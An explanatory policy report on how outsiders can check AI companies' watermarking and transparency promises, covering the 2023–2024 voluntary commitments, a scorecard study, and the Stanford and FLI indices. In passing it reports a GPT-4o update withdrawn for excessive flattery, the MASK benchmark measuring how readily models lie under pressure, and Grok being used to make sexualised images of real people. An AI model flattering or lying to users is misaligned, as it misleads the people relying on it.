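# Checking AI companies' self-reports: watermarking and transparency commitments as a test

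## What AI companies promised and how their content is marked

AI companies describe their own safety practices in reports on new models, policies on what they will test for, answers to surveys and legislators, and notices when something goes wrong. These are all self-reports, and outsiders often cannot observe the practices they describe. Companies also make commitments, which are public promises about what they will do later. Outsiders have to decide how far to believe the reports and how much to expect of the promises. The promise to mark pictures, video and sound made with AI, so that people can tell where they came from, is easier to check than most because the results end up in public.

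In January 2026, a man named Weber used AI to make a picture of people in military fatigues leading the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro off a plane in US custody, and posted it on X. US forces had in fact seized Maduro on 3 January, as the British fact-checkers at Full Fact noted. A Polish member of the European Parliament reshared the picture as real, and several online outlets presented it as a real photo, according to Euronews (2026). Google had promised in 2023 to mark AI images, and it had marked this one with SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind. The news agency AFP and other agencies quickly debunked the picture, pointing out that Google's chatbot Gemini had found the watermark (AFP in Malay Mail, 2026). Weber later replied to his own post, saying he had made the picture with AI, but almost nobody engaged with the reply and the picture kept spreading.

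So Google did what it had promised, but the picture still fooled people because of the route pictures take from the tool that makes them to the people who see them.

### From the generator to the viewer

A company can mark content when its AI tool generates it. It can watermark the content itself by slightly changing pixels, sound or word choices in ways that a suitable detector can find. SynthID works this way. The company can also attach provenance metadata to the file, which records where the content came from, much as a photograph's file can hold the date and camera model. The industry standard for this metadata is C2PA, which shares its name with the coalition that maintains it. C2PA metadata carries a digital signature that shows whether someone has altered the record, and users see it under the name Content Credentials. Some companies also add a visible logo. OpenAI's video tool Sora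 and Google's rival tool Veo both put a visible mark on their videos and invisible metadata in the files, according to The Star's *AI videos have flooded social media. No one was ready* (2025).

A watermark is embedded in the pixels, so it stays with the file when the file moves, though heavy editing can damage it. Metadata is much easier to lose, often without any ill intent. Mantzarlis (2025), in *The Indicator Guide to AI labels*, found that saving an AI video to his laptop before uploading it to a different platform stripped the metadata that many services rely on, and that cropping the video did the same.

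A label is a notice that viewers can see, and platforms usually add it. To do so, a platform has to read the metadata or run a detector, then decide whether to show anything and where. The Washington Post tested this by uploading an AI video, with its marker in place, to eight major social platforms. According to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused trouble, only YouTube added any warning, and that was out of view in the clip's description. All eight platforms stripped the marker from the file, so nobody who came across the clip afterwards could have checked its origin.

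Generator and platform can belong to the same company. Google and Meta make AI tools and also run places where people post the results, and OpenAI joined them in autumn 2025. As Mantzarlis observes, regulators have mostly concentrated on the makers of the tools, although China began in September 2025 to require platforms to review and label AI content. (The European Union and California have also written marking duties into law.)

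If the platform shows a label, the viewer doesn't have to do anything. Otherwise the viewer needs a detector, a tool that checks whether content carries a particular company's mark. For example, Full Fact ran versions of the Maduro picture through Google's reverse image search, which flagged some of them as made with Google AI. A SynthID mark is good evidence that someone made or altered a picture with a Google tool or another tool that uses SynthID, but a picture without one might be a photograph, the work of another company's generator, or a copy in which someone has damaged the mark. The viewer also has to be suspicious already to think of running the check.

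### The voluntary promises

The companies' promises to mark content come mainly from three agreements, all of them voluntary.

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced the first commitments, from seven US companies. AGORA's archive of AI policy documents includes them as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. Eight more companies signed that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) announced Apple as the sixteenth signatory in July 2024.

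The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight promises by AI companies. One, which covers audio and images but not text, is to develop ways for users to tell when content is AI-generated and tools for checking whether a given piece came from the company's own system. Another is to publish a report on the safety tests and limitations of every significant new model within scope. Companies usually call this report a system card or model card.

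No outside group was assigned to check whether the companies kept their commitments. On the day the commitments were announced, the Associated Press wrote in PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) that some of them called for third-party oversight. This oversight was limited to the companies letting outside experts test models for dangers and encouraging outsiders to report faults. Journalists and independent researchers checked compliance on their own initiative, and a year later Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* called adherence patchy.

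The promise to encourage outsiders to report faults is an example of why even that verdict was hard to reach. Google, Microsoft and Meta ran bounty programmes that paid people for finding faults, but excluded jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model past its safeguards. Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who had assessed the companies' safety efforts, told Transformer that the promise was so vague that a programme that excluded jailbreaks arguably complied.

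The companies said in 2023 that they intended the commitments to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues. By October 2025, Mantzarlis was calling the commitments "now-defunct".

The second agreement concerned elections. Technology companies announced it in February 2024 at the Munich Security Conference, an annual gathering on international security. The Brennan Center (2024), a law and policy institute in New York, counted twenty companies at that point, and the conference's page on the accord now lists 27. Several, including TikTok, Snap and X, run social platforms, so the accord covered more of the steps by which content reaches viewers than the White House list did.

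The wording of the AI Elections Accord's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024) was also softer. The companies speak of "working toward" attaching machine-readable information to realistic AI content, "as appropriate", and of "seeking to detect" deceptive election content on their platforms. They promised to be open with the public about how they dealt with such content. The commitments ran only through 2024 and did not cover tools meant mainly for business customers. Rachel Orey of the Bipartisan Policy Center said in PBS's *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* that the language "isn't quite as strong as one might have expected". The Munich Security Conference coordinates the signatories and arranges meetings, but the accord set up no audit.

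The third agreement, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, dates from the AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) announced that the British and South Korean governments had secured it from sixteen companies, including one from China and two from the United Arab Emirates. One clause covers marking, in a list of existing good practices that the companies said they would follow. The companies also made a new commitment to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. A safety framework is a company's policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

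The companies also promised to be open with the public about how they carried out these commitments, except where this would increase risk or give away sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) commits each company to explain "how, if at all" it involves outsiders in assessing whether it follows its framework, so a company could keep that promise by saying it involves none. Four more companies signed in February 2025 (MLex, 2025).

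| Agreement | Signatories | Listed by |
|---|---|---|
| White House, July 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | AGORA |
| White House, September 2023 | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability | White House |
| White House, July 2024 | Apple | White House |
| Munich elections accord, from February 2024 | Ten White House signatories (Adobe, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Stability) and seventeen others (ARM, ElevenLabs, Gen, GitHub, Intuit, LG AI Research, LinkedIn, McAfee, NetApp, Nota, Snap, TikTok, TrendMicro, TrueMedia, TruePic, X, ZEFR) | Munich Security Conference |
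| Seoul, May 2024 | Nine White House signatories (Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI) and seven others (G42, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, xAI, Zhipu.ai) | UK government |
| Seoul, added February 2025 | 01.ai, Magic, MiniMax, Nvidia | MLex |

### A review of the elections accord

A year after the Munich accord, the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) reviewed what companies had reported about their progress on the accord's eight commitments, one of which was openness with the public. Companies had three occasions to report. Senator Mark Warner wrote to signatories in May 2024, the accord's website published updates that September, and the Brennan Center sent questions to all 27 companies in December. Warner received some response from 85 percent of the signatories,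 fewer than half contributed to the website, and twelve answered the Brennan Center. Averaged over the three occasions, companies addressed about two thirds of the commitments.

The reviewers then rated each company on each commitment as met, partly met or not met. They assumed good faith and took every claim as true, as the Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) explains, so a rating mostly reflects how fully a company described its work. For example, Google wrote a general sentence about supporting media literacy for the accord's website, and the reviewers rated its public education commitment partly met. When Google told Warner about its election information panels, €25 million for media literacy programmes and support for a fact-checking fund, they rated the same commitment met. The overall table uses each company's best rating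 from the three occasions, which favours companies that gave at least one strong response.

The "not met" rating is also hard to interpret. In 65.5 percent of cases, a company got that rating because it submitted no report, though it may still have done the work. The Brennan Center acknowledges these limits and puts much of the blame on the accord, which had no agreed measures of progress and no way for outsiders to audit compliance. That seems fair. The review is good evidence of which companies were willing to report on their work, but weak evidence of which ones marked their content.

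### Follow-through, accuracy and completeness

A single rating of "not met" can hide quite different failings, and it helps to keep three questions apart.

Follow-through is whether a company did what it promised. This is simple to check for the Seoul frameworks, because a framework is either published or it isn't. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Months after the deadline, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed four of the sixteen original signatories as still without a framework: Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. A company can miss a deadline like this without having said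 anything false about what it does.

A company's statement about its practice is accurate if it was true when the company made it. Amazon told Warner that it had put invisible watermarks on the output of its Titan Image Generator, according to the Brennan Center's notes on each company. The accuracy of that statement doesn't depend on what Amazon had promised in Munich. An outsider could have tested the claim, since Amazon offered a tool for checking Titan images.

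A report is complete if it includes the facts a reader needs, even unfavourable ones. Anthropic's reply to Warner covered seven of the eight commitments and left out the one on educating the public. A letter like that can be entirely true without telling the reader whether the company did anything about the missing commitment. The Brennan Center rated that commitment "not met", which is a reasonable way to score an omission but doesn't show what Anthropic had done.

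### Why marking makes a useful test

Most of what companies promised in these agreements happens inside the companies, where outsiders can't see it. For example, the White House signatories all promised red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital policy group, complained to Transformer that even where companies claimed thorough red-teaming, "we don't actually know the results". Outsiders can check marking without relying only on the company's word. Anyone with an account can make a picture, look at the metadata in the file, run the company's detector if it is public, and post the picture to see what other users see.

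Outside checks work less well for text. A text watermark is a statistical pattern in the choice of words, and detecting it requires a secret key that the company holds. An outsider without the key or a detector that uses it can't tell whether the company has watermarked its text. Invisible image watermarks have the same problem when the company doesn't share its detector.

The other difficulty is that labeling depends on several parties. When a viewer sees no label, the generator may never have marked the picture, a user may have cropped it, or the platform may have stripped the mark or read it without showing a label. In the Washington Post's test, the clip had its marker when it was uploaded, so the loss happened on the platforms. Someone who saw only the finished post could not have known that, and might well have blamed the company whose generator made the video. A fair test of that company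 therefore has to start with a file straight from the generator.

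## Turning a promise into claims that can be checked

Someone checking a file straight from a generator can look for a mark, but they also need to know what the company promised about that file. The White House commitments are little help because they describe good conduct in general terms and set no conditions for when a company has done enough. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to supply those conditions afterwards in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, and answered each one for all sixteen signatories, giving 480 scores.

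### How the wording became questions

Each indicator is a word-for-word excerpt from the commitments. In the marking commitment, the companies agree to develop "robust mechanisms", including provenance systems, watermarks or both, for audio or visual content from their public systems. They also promise tools or APIs (interfaces through which other software uses a model) for checking whether a particular piece of content came from their system. They pledge to work with other companies and standards bodies, "as appropriate", on a technical framework for distinguishing AI content from content made by people. Wang and colleagues drew four indicators from this commitment, one each for audio marking, visual marking, the detection tool and the work on standards.

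An excerpt doesn't settle what counts as a yes, so the scorers also wrote criteria. For visual content, a company had to have developed and deployed a system for marking pictures from any of its publicly available models. For other commitments, the scorers had to invent more. The companies had promised, for example, to empower their trust and safety teams, the staff who deal with harmful uses of a product. The scorers decided that a company had to name such a team and document that it had enough resources or authority. They refined the criteria as disagreements came up during scoring, so the criteria partly reflect the documents they had already seen.

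Wang and colleagues used only what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, leaving out press reports, leaks and outside analysis. They first collected each company's main documents, such as model cards, technical reports, blog posts and policies. For each pair of company and indicator, they then used a script to ask Perplexity, an AI search service, a standard question about what the company had done since the beginning of 2023 that might fit the indicator. They read the pages that Perplexity linked to and added the relevant ones to what they had found by hand.

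Two authors then scored every pair separately, each giving a source and a quotation. They agreed on 363 of the 480, or 75.6 percent, and all four authors settled the rest together. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, but it's less impressive than it sounds, because about half of the final answers were yes, and two people guessing at that rate would agree about half the time. The paper attributes much of the disagreement to the commitments' vague wording, which seems right.

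### What a zero means

A score of 1 means that the search found a public document that adequately showed the company had met that part of the commitment. A score of 0 means that the search found no such document. The company may have done nothing, done the work without publishing anything about it, published something the scorers found inadequate, or published something they missed because the company had buried or retired the page. Wang and colleagues point out that only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company could therefore meet any of the other seven and still score zero on it.

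For example, they found no public information on how Google protected the weights of its Gemini models during training, so they gave Google a zero for that indicator. (Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run the model.) That score doesn't show that Google left the weights unprotected.

Wang and colleagues describe no stage at which companies could see draft scores and correct them. A company could influence its score through what it published before the cut-off, which Wang and colleagues consider fair because every company had the same control. But the paper first appeared in August 2025, more than seven months after the cut-off, so by then a company could only dispute individual scores. Wang and colleagues made this fairly easy by releasing all 480 scores with the reasons and sources for them. In 2024, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review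 had instead asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and six replied. Wang and colleagues say her findings largely agree with theirs.

### The overall results

OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 indicators, or 83 percent. Apple scored lowest, with four, or 13 percent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average for all sixteen companies differs between versions of the paper. Wang and colleagues gave 52 percent in August 2025 and 53 percent in a revised abstract that September. The version published in conference proceedings in October gives 54 percent in its abstract and 53.3 percent in its results. The company scores above come from the published version, so the matching average is 53.3 percent.

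The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17 percent and eleven companies at zero. The published results section gives 22.9 percent for the same commitment, and the difference seems to come from how Palantir was scored. The detailed scores give Palantir all three security points by default because it doesn't develop frontier models, while the summary gives it zero. Adding those three points produces exactly 22.9 percent and leaves ten companies at zero, so a scoring decision alone can move the average by about six percentage points.

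The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the safe development of advanced AI. They averaged 74 percent, against 41 percent for the other ten companies. Companies that signed in July 2023 also did better than those that signed that September. Wang and colleagues suggest that the commitments suited the first group's business better. The difference may also arise because large AI developers publish more documents of every kind, and this method relies entirely on documents. Forum members also scored higher partly because the scorers gave them credit on two indicators about sharing information simply for belonging to the Forum.

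### The scores on marking

Marking was the best-scoring commitment, at 92 percent, but some of those points were given by default. In the scores by company, "Default" means that the scorers gave the point because the company's main model didn't generate that type of content.

| Company | Audio | Visual content | Detection tool | Work on standards | Evidence cited for visual content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
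| Adobe | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Content Credentials in its Firefly image tool |
| Amazon | Default | Yes | Yes | Yes | Statement that its Nova models watermark every image and video |
| Apple | No | No | No | No | Only a stated intention to label images in their metadata |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | SynthID |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Visible indicators on photorealistic images |
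| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Provenance metadata from its AI services |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Description of tamper-resistant watermarking |
| Stability AI | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Content Credentials in its API |
| Anthropic, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Nvidia, Palantir, Scale AI | Default | Default | Default | Default | None needed |
| Salesforce | Default | Default | Unclear | Default | None needed |

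(The summary credits Salesforce with all four indicators, but the detailed table records no evidence of a detection tool.)

Half of the signatories therefore got their marking points because they don't make pictures or sound. Inflection, Palantir and Scale AI each earned eleven points in the whole study, four of them this way. If the scorers had left out the indicators that didn't apply, Inflection would have had 7 out of 26, or 27 percent, instead of 37 percent. The eight companies that do make such content earned 26 out of 31 points, not counting Amazon's default point for audio. Wang and colleagues give the same figure for this group, 83.9 percent, which is still higher than for any other commitment.

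The default rule also fits poorly with the choice of models. The scorers picked a flagship model for each company, and gave Nvidia its points because its flagship, Nemotron, doesn't generate audio or images. OpenAI's flagship was o1, Meta's was Llama 3.3 and Microsoft's was Phi-4, which all produce text, but the scorers gave these three companies credit for marking in other products. A company with an image tool outside its flagship could have passed by default without anyone checking the tool.

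The evidence behind a "yes" also varies. Apple's stated intention to label images earned no point, which seems reasonable, but Meta got the point for a detection tool because it had mentioned building tools to identify markers at scale. Meta's audio point is based on AudioSeal, a technique for watermarking AI-generated speech, and the scorers' explanation names no Meta product that used it. Amazon had a working detector for images from its older Titan generator but was still rolling out the update for Nova. Meta and Amazon may well have deserved their points, but readers can't tell from a "yes" alone whether it refers to a finished product or a research paper.

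### The marking promise rewritten

Amazon's statement that every image or video from Nova has a digital watermark is more definite than the White House text. It names a family of models and two types of content, and "every" allows no exceptions. A tester would still need several other details. The table compares the White House wording with a checkable version for Nova's images. The date and numbers are illustrative, and Amazon has not promised them.

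| Detail | White House wording | A version that someone could check |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Public systems "within scope" | Every Nova model that generates images |
| Type of content | Audio or visual | Still images, with a separate claim for video |
| Access route | Not specified | Images from Amazon's own app and images from the API both carry the watermark |
| Start date | Systems introduced after the company has developed its watermarking system | Every image generated from 1 January 2025 |
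| Edits the mark survives | "Robust" | The detector still finds the mark in 95 of 100 images after a screenshot, and in 95 of 100 after a crop that removes a quarter of the picture |
| Who can run the detector | Not specified | Anyone, free of charge and without a contract with Amazon |

Each claim can now fail separately. Suppose images from the app carried the watermark and images from the API didn't. Under the White House wording, people could argue about whether Amazon had kept its promise. Under the rewritten version, the claim about the app would be true and the one about the API would be false, so anyone could see which part needed fixing.

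The access route also matters for Stability AI, which got its point for visual content because it had built Content Credentials into its API. But Stability AI also releases model weights for anyone to download, and people who run a model on their own computers don't use the API. The evidence for that point therefore doesn't cover the images they make.

The promise doesn't define "robust", and the same sentence allows provenance metadata instead of a watermark. Metadata is easily lost, so a company that attaches nothing else could honestly claim only that its files carry a signed record when they leave the tool. This claim is much narrower than one of robust marking, but a tester could check it in a minute.

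The clause on detection tools has a similar gap. A company can satisfy it by developing a tool and keeping it private, and the scoring criterion doesn't require outside access either. OpenAI got its point for a tool that estimates the likelihood that an image came from DALL-E 3, its image generator at the time. A checkable claim about such a tool should also state how often it misses OpenAI's own images and how often it wrongly flags other images. Otherwise, a tester who gets a surprising result can't tell whether the mark or the detector is at fault.

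The start date is also odd, because the promise applies only to systems a company introduces after developing its watermarking, and there is no deadline for developing it. Products already on the market are exempt, and the longer a company takes to develop a watermark, the more products it can launch without one.

### What the promise never covered

Some content falls outside the promise however carefully anyone rewrites it. For example, the promise doesn't cover text, so a company can release a chatbot that writes convincing fake news articles without having to mark them. This omission is also why companies that mainly produce text got full scores in the study.

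The July 2023 commitments also apply only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with the frontier defined by examples such as GPT-4 for text and DALL-E 2 for images. Read literally, this lets a company release a new image generator no better than DALL-E 2 and leave its pictures unmarked. A model's overall capability is a poor guide to whether one of its pictures will fool somebody.

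When eight more companies joined in September, the White House changed the comparison to "the current most advanced model produced by the company" making the commitment. The same image generator could then be covered at a company with weak models but exempt at a company with a better one. Under either text, a company could leave out a smaller and cheaper version of its best model, which may be the version most people use. Neither text explains how to measure "overall more powerful", so an outsider who finds an unmarked picture may be unable to establish that the promise applied to it.

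Where an indicator concerned a particular model, Wang and colleagues scored the flagship model. They acknowledged that other models might also be in scope, but didn't try to determine this for each product. This was practical with 480 scores to assign, but it means that a "yes" on marking doesn't show that a company marks everything the promise covers.

### Better promises, and the limits of reading documents

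Wang and colleagues make three recommendations for future commitments. Each commitment should be worded precisely, stating a specific goal and describing the evidence that would show a company had reached it. It should also be aimed at the companies it fits. It makes little sense to hold Palantir to the same requirements for protecting model weights as OpenAI, or to give Anthropic credit for marking images when it doesn't generate any. Finally, the public should be able to verify what companies have done, for instance through a report that each company publishes six months after signing.

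Making a promise precise could require a long technical list, which companies may refuse to sign or which may soon be out of date. Wang and colleagues answer that the details can go in an appendix while the promise itself stays short. This would suit marking, because signatories could update a list of edits or products without renegotiating the commitment.

The proposed report would be another self-report, though, and its value would depend on how specific it was. Eight of the sixteen companies had already published accounts of their progress, and Wang and colleagues disagreed with parts of them. Salesforce, for example, counted its bug bounty programme towards the commitment on outside reporting without specifying that the programme covered its AI systems. Wang and colleagues preferred Anthropic's progress page, which lists each commitment beside the actions the company has taken, but they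 added that such a page doesn't show that Anthropic met their standard.

The main objection to the study is that it scores what companies publish rather than what they do, so a careful company that says little gets zeros, while one with a large communications department can collect points for practices that nobody has tested. Amazon's point for watermarking rests on its own statement about Nova, and the scorers didn't generate an image to check it. They also gave credit for a helpful step even when the company did something else that worked against it. For example, Meta got its point for protecting children through partnerships with child-safety organisations, although the end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

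Wang and colleagues accept much of this, but argue that it is appropriate to judge the companies on what they disclose because they made these promises in public and have said they support transparency. They also note that at least one company had met each indicator on weight security, which suggests that the others could disclose more without much risk.

The objection is stronger when a company had a reason to keep quiet. Publishing details of how it watches for insiders stealing weights could help a thief, so a zero there is weak evidence that the company does nothing. A reward for reporting faults only works if people know about it, so Wang and colleagues were surprised that eight companies scored zero on that commitment. Marking is more like the reward, because a mark is of little use if nobody knows to look for it. Apple's zero on visual content is therefore fairly good evidence that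 it had no working system at the cut-off, though checking an image straight from Apple's tool would have given better evidence.

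## What the independent indices measure and what they verify

The scorecard on the White House commitments covered one set of promises at one date. Two other projects score AI companies regularly and on a much wider range of practices. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), measures how much companies disclose. This is its third edition, by researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), now in its fourth edition, grades how responsibly companies develop AI. It comes from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Both projects depend heavily on what companies say about themselves.

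### How the transparency index produces a score

A foundation model is a large AI model that can serve as the basis for many different products. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen developers of these models on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Thirty-four indicators cover what goes into a model, such as training data and computing power. Thirty cover the model itself, including its risks and how the company tested for them. The other 36 cover what happens after release, such as who uses the model and what the company's rules forbid.

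The team first wrote the indicators and asked outside researchers to review them. Each indicator has a definition, notes on what would earn the point and an example of a good answer. The team then asked 23 companies to each write a report addressing all 100 indicators for its main model. Seven agreed. The team chose six more companies and compiled those reports itself from websites, model cards, papers and filings with regulators.

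The researchers also had an AI agent search for information on these six companies. On average, it found relevant material they had missed on 13 indicators per company, and it missed material they had found on eight. They still had to check everything it found, because some of it only looked relevant.

Two members of the team then independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 89.4 percent of the 1,300 scores and settled the other 138 by discussion. Next, the team sent draft scores to all thirteen companies, including those that hadn't written a report. Companies clarified, corrected or updated their answers on an average of 18.9 indicators, and the average score rose by 9.71 points. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 19 points.

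Wan and colleagues rely on the companies' word both when they collect the reports and when companies respond to their draft scores. They describe no step at which anyone compares a disclosed figure with outside evidence. For example, one indicator is whether a company discloses what its model cost to build. Only two companies did. IBM estimated $10 million, including $4 million for processing data, and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, put its cost at $7 million to $8 million. A badly wrong figure would also have earned the point. For some indicators, a company can earn the point by explaining that it doesn't have the information and naming the company that does, such as a cloud provider that has the figures for electricity use.

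Readers can check some of the points themselves, such as whether a company has published a model's weights, its terms of use or a log of changes. They have no similar way to check what a company pays the people who produce its training data.

The table shows the final scores. Stanford CRFM (2025) publishes the thirteen reports behind them, so readers can at least see what each company said.

| Company | Model | Who wrote the initial report | Score out of 100 |
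|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | Company | 95 |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | Company | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | Company | 66 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | Researchers | 46 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | Company | 41 |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | Company | 39 |
| OpenAI | o3 | Company | 35 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | Researchers | 32 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | Company | 31 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | Researchers | 26 |
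| Mistral | Medium 3 | Researchers | 18 |
| Midjourney | V7 | Researchers | 14 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | Researchers | 14 |

(The paper gives two different scores for Anthropic and two for Meta. The scores in the table are the ones that produce the paper's stated average of 40.69.)

Several companies that matter for marking are missing. Adobe, Apple and Microsoft declined to take part, and Stability AI didn't reply. These four make up half of the eight White House signatories that make pictures or sound.

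### What the fall from 58 to 41 means

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. The researchers changed their method in both 2024 and 2025, so the scores don't necessarily show that companies became more open and then less so. In 2023 the researchers compiled all the information themselves. In 2024 they kept the same indicators but asked companies to write reports, and companies made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators, which accounts for much of that year's rise.

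In 2025 the researchers changed the indicators. Of the 100, 55 are new, 36 are adapted from old ones and nine are unchanged. Some are also stricter. Previously, a company could earn a point for a uselessly broad description of its model's capabilities, such as "text generation". Now it has to list the capabilities it specifically targeted in the later stages of training.

The group of companies changed too. Four of the thirteen were new to the index, and they averaged 21.5 points. The nine companies with scores in both years fell by an average of five or six points, based on changes that Wan and colleagues and Stanford CRFM report. So most of the 17-point drop in the overall average comes from scoring different companies, and the stricter indicators may explain part of the rest.

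Some companies did become less open. In 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the provider of its computing power, but in 2025 it gave no answer. AI21 Labs had said that its training data came to 1.2 trillion tokens (the pieces of text a model processes), but it didn't disclose the size for its newer model. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* points out that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4. These comparisons are better evidence than the change in the average because they follow one company on one question, but they can mislead when the model changes. Mistral did worse on the indicator for open weights because the researchers scored its open Mistral 7B model in 2024 and its closed Medium 3 model in 2025.

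Stanford CRFM reports that 30 percent of the companies it contacted agreed to write reports in 2025, down from 74 percent the year before.

### The indicator on detecting AI content

One indicator in the transparency index is whether the company discloses the mechanisms "used for detecting content generated by this model". It is one of five indicators on safeguards after release, and the paper gives each company's result for the group as a percentage. AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, OpenAI and Writer earned all five points, and therefore this one. DeepSeek earned none. Alibaba earned two, but the paper's comparison of Alibaba with DeepSeek shows that both were for other safeguards. The percentages for Meta, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI don't show whether they earned this point.

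These results provide little evidence about the marking of pictures and sound. The paper lists only one of the thirteen models, Midjourney's, as producing images, and the other twelve produce text. The definition also requires only disclosure, so a company can meet it without marking everything its model produces or letting outsiders use a detector.

### How FLI produces a grade

FLI begins with 37 indicators in six domains. It selected nine companies for the Summer 2026 edition, mainly by how well their models performed on a public leaderboard in April, while making sure to include at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia.

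FLI's staff then collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, research papers, news reports and the results of safety benchmarks, which are standard tests that researchers run on many models. FLI also sent every company a survey about matters that companies seldom disclose, such as whistleblower protections. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai (the Chinese company also known as Zhipu) answered it, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI didn't. The staff arranged the evidence in grading sheets, with an entry for each company under each indicator.

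Seven outside experts in AI and its governance read the sheets and graded the companies from A+ to F. Each reviewer graded only the domains that matched their expertise and gave each company one grade per domain. They could weight the indicators as they saw fit. FLI averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domains to get the overall score.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
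|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
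| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

(FLI's scorecard gives OpenAI a C, while its text gives a C+. The other overall grades follow a rule under which a C+ needs at least 2.3 points, so OpenAI just misses it.)

FLI states that it "cannot independently verify individual company claims" and has to assume that official reports are truthful. For example, OpenAI told FLI that it has formal plans for responding to safety incidents and can quickly withdraw a model update worldwide. It cited its withdrawal of a GPT-4o update that had made the model too flattering. Outsiders could see the withdrawal, but they can't see the plans or tell whether staff follow them.

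Some of FLI's evidence doesn't depend on the companies, especially in the domain on current harms. For example, FLI used the MASK benchmark, which tests how readily a model lies under pressure. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 9.9 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 53.8, where lower is better. The benchmark tests the models directly, so a company can't improve its score by describing its model more favourably.

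FLI also drew on journalists' investigations. In January 2026, after users had made sexualised pictures of real people with xAI's chatbot Grok, xAI said it had stopped the Grok account on X from editing people into revealing clothing. The Guardian later reported that people could still make such pictures in the separate Grok app and share them on X. xAI's statement may have been accurate, since it covered only the account on X, but it was badly incomplete as a description of what Grok could still do. FLI's reviewers gave xAI an F for current harms.

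Those benchmarks and investigations still leave a lot out. One reviewer called the domain "not a fully representative assessment of current harm", and FLI agrees that it probably understates the harm. In the governance domain, much of the evidence is policies and survey answers, so the reviewers have to rely more on the companies.

### The watermarking sheet

Watermarking is one of the nine indicators under current harms. FLI defines it as a matter of "real-world implementation rather than research prototypes", and includes how well detection works and whether the public can use the detector. Its grading sheet covers text and images, with these entries:

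| Company | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | SynthID | SynthID, with limited access to the detector |
| OpenAI | None, though it has developed a method | C2PA metadata only |
| Meta | None found | Visible labels, invisible watermarks and metadata |
| Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Z.ai | Yes, because a Chinese national standard requires it | Yes, on the same grounds |
| Anthropic, Mistral, xAI | None found | None found |

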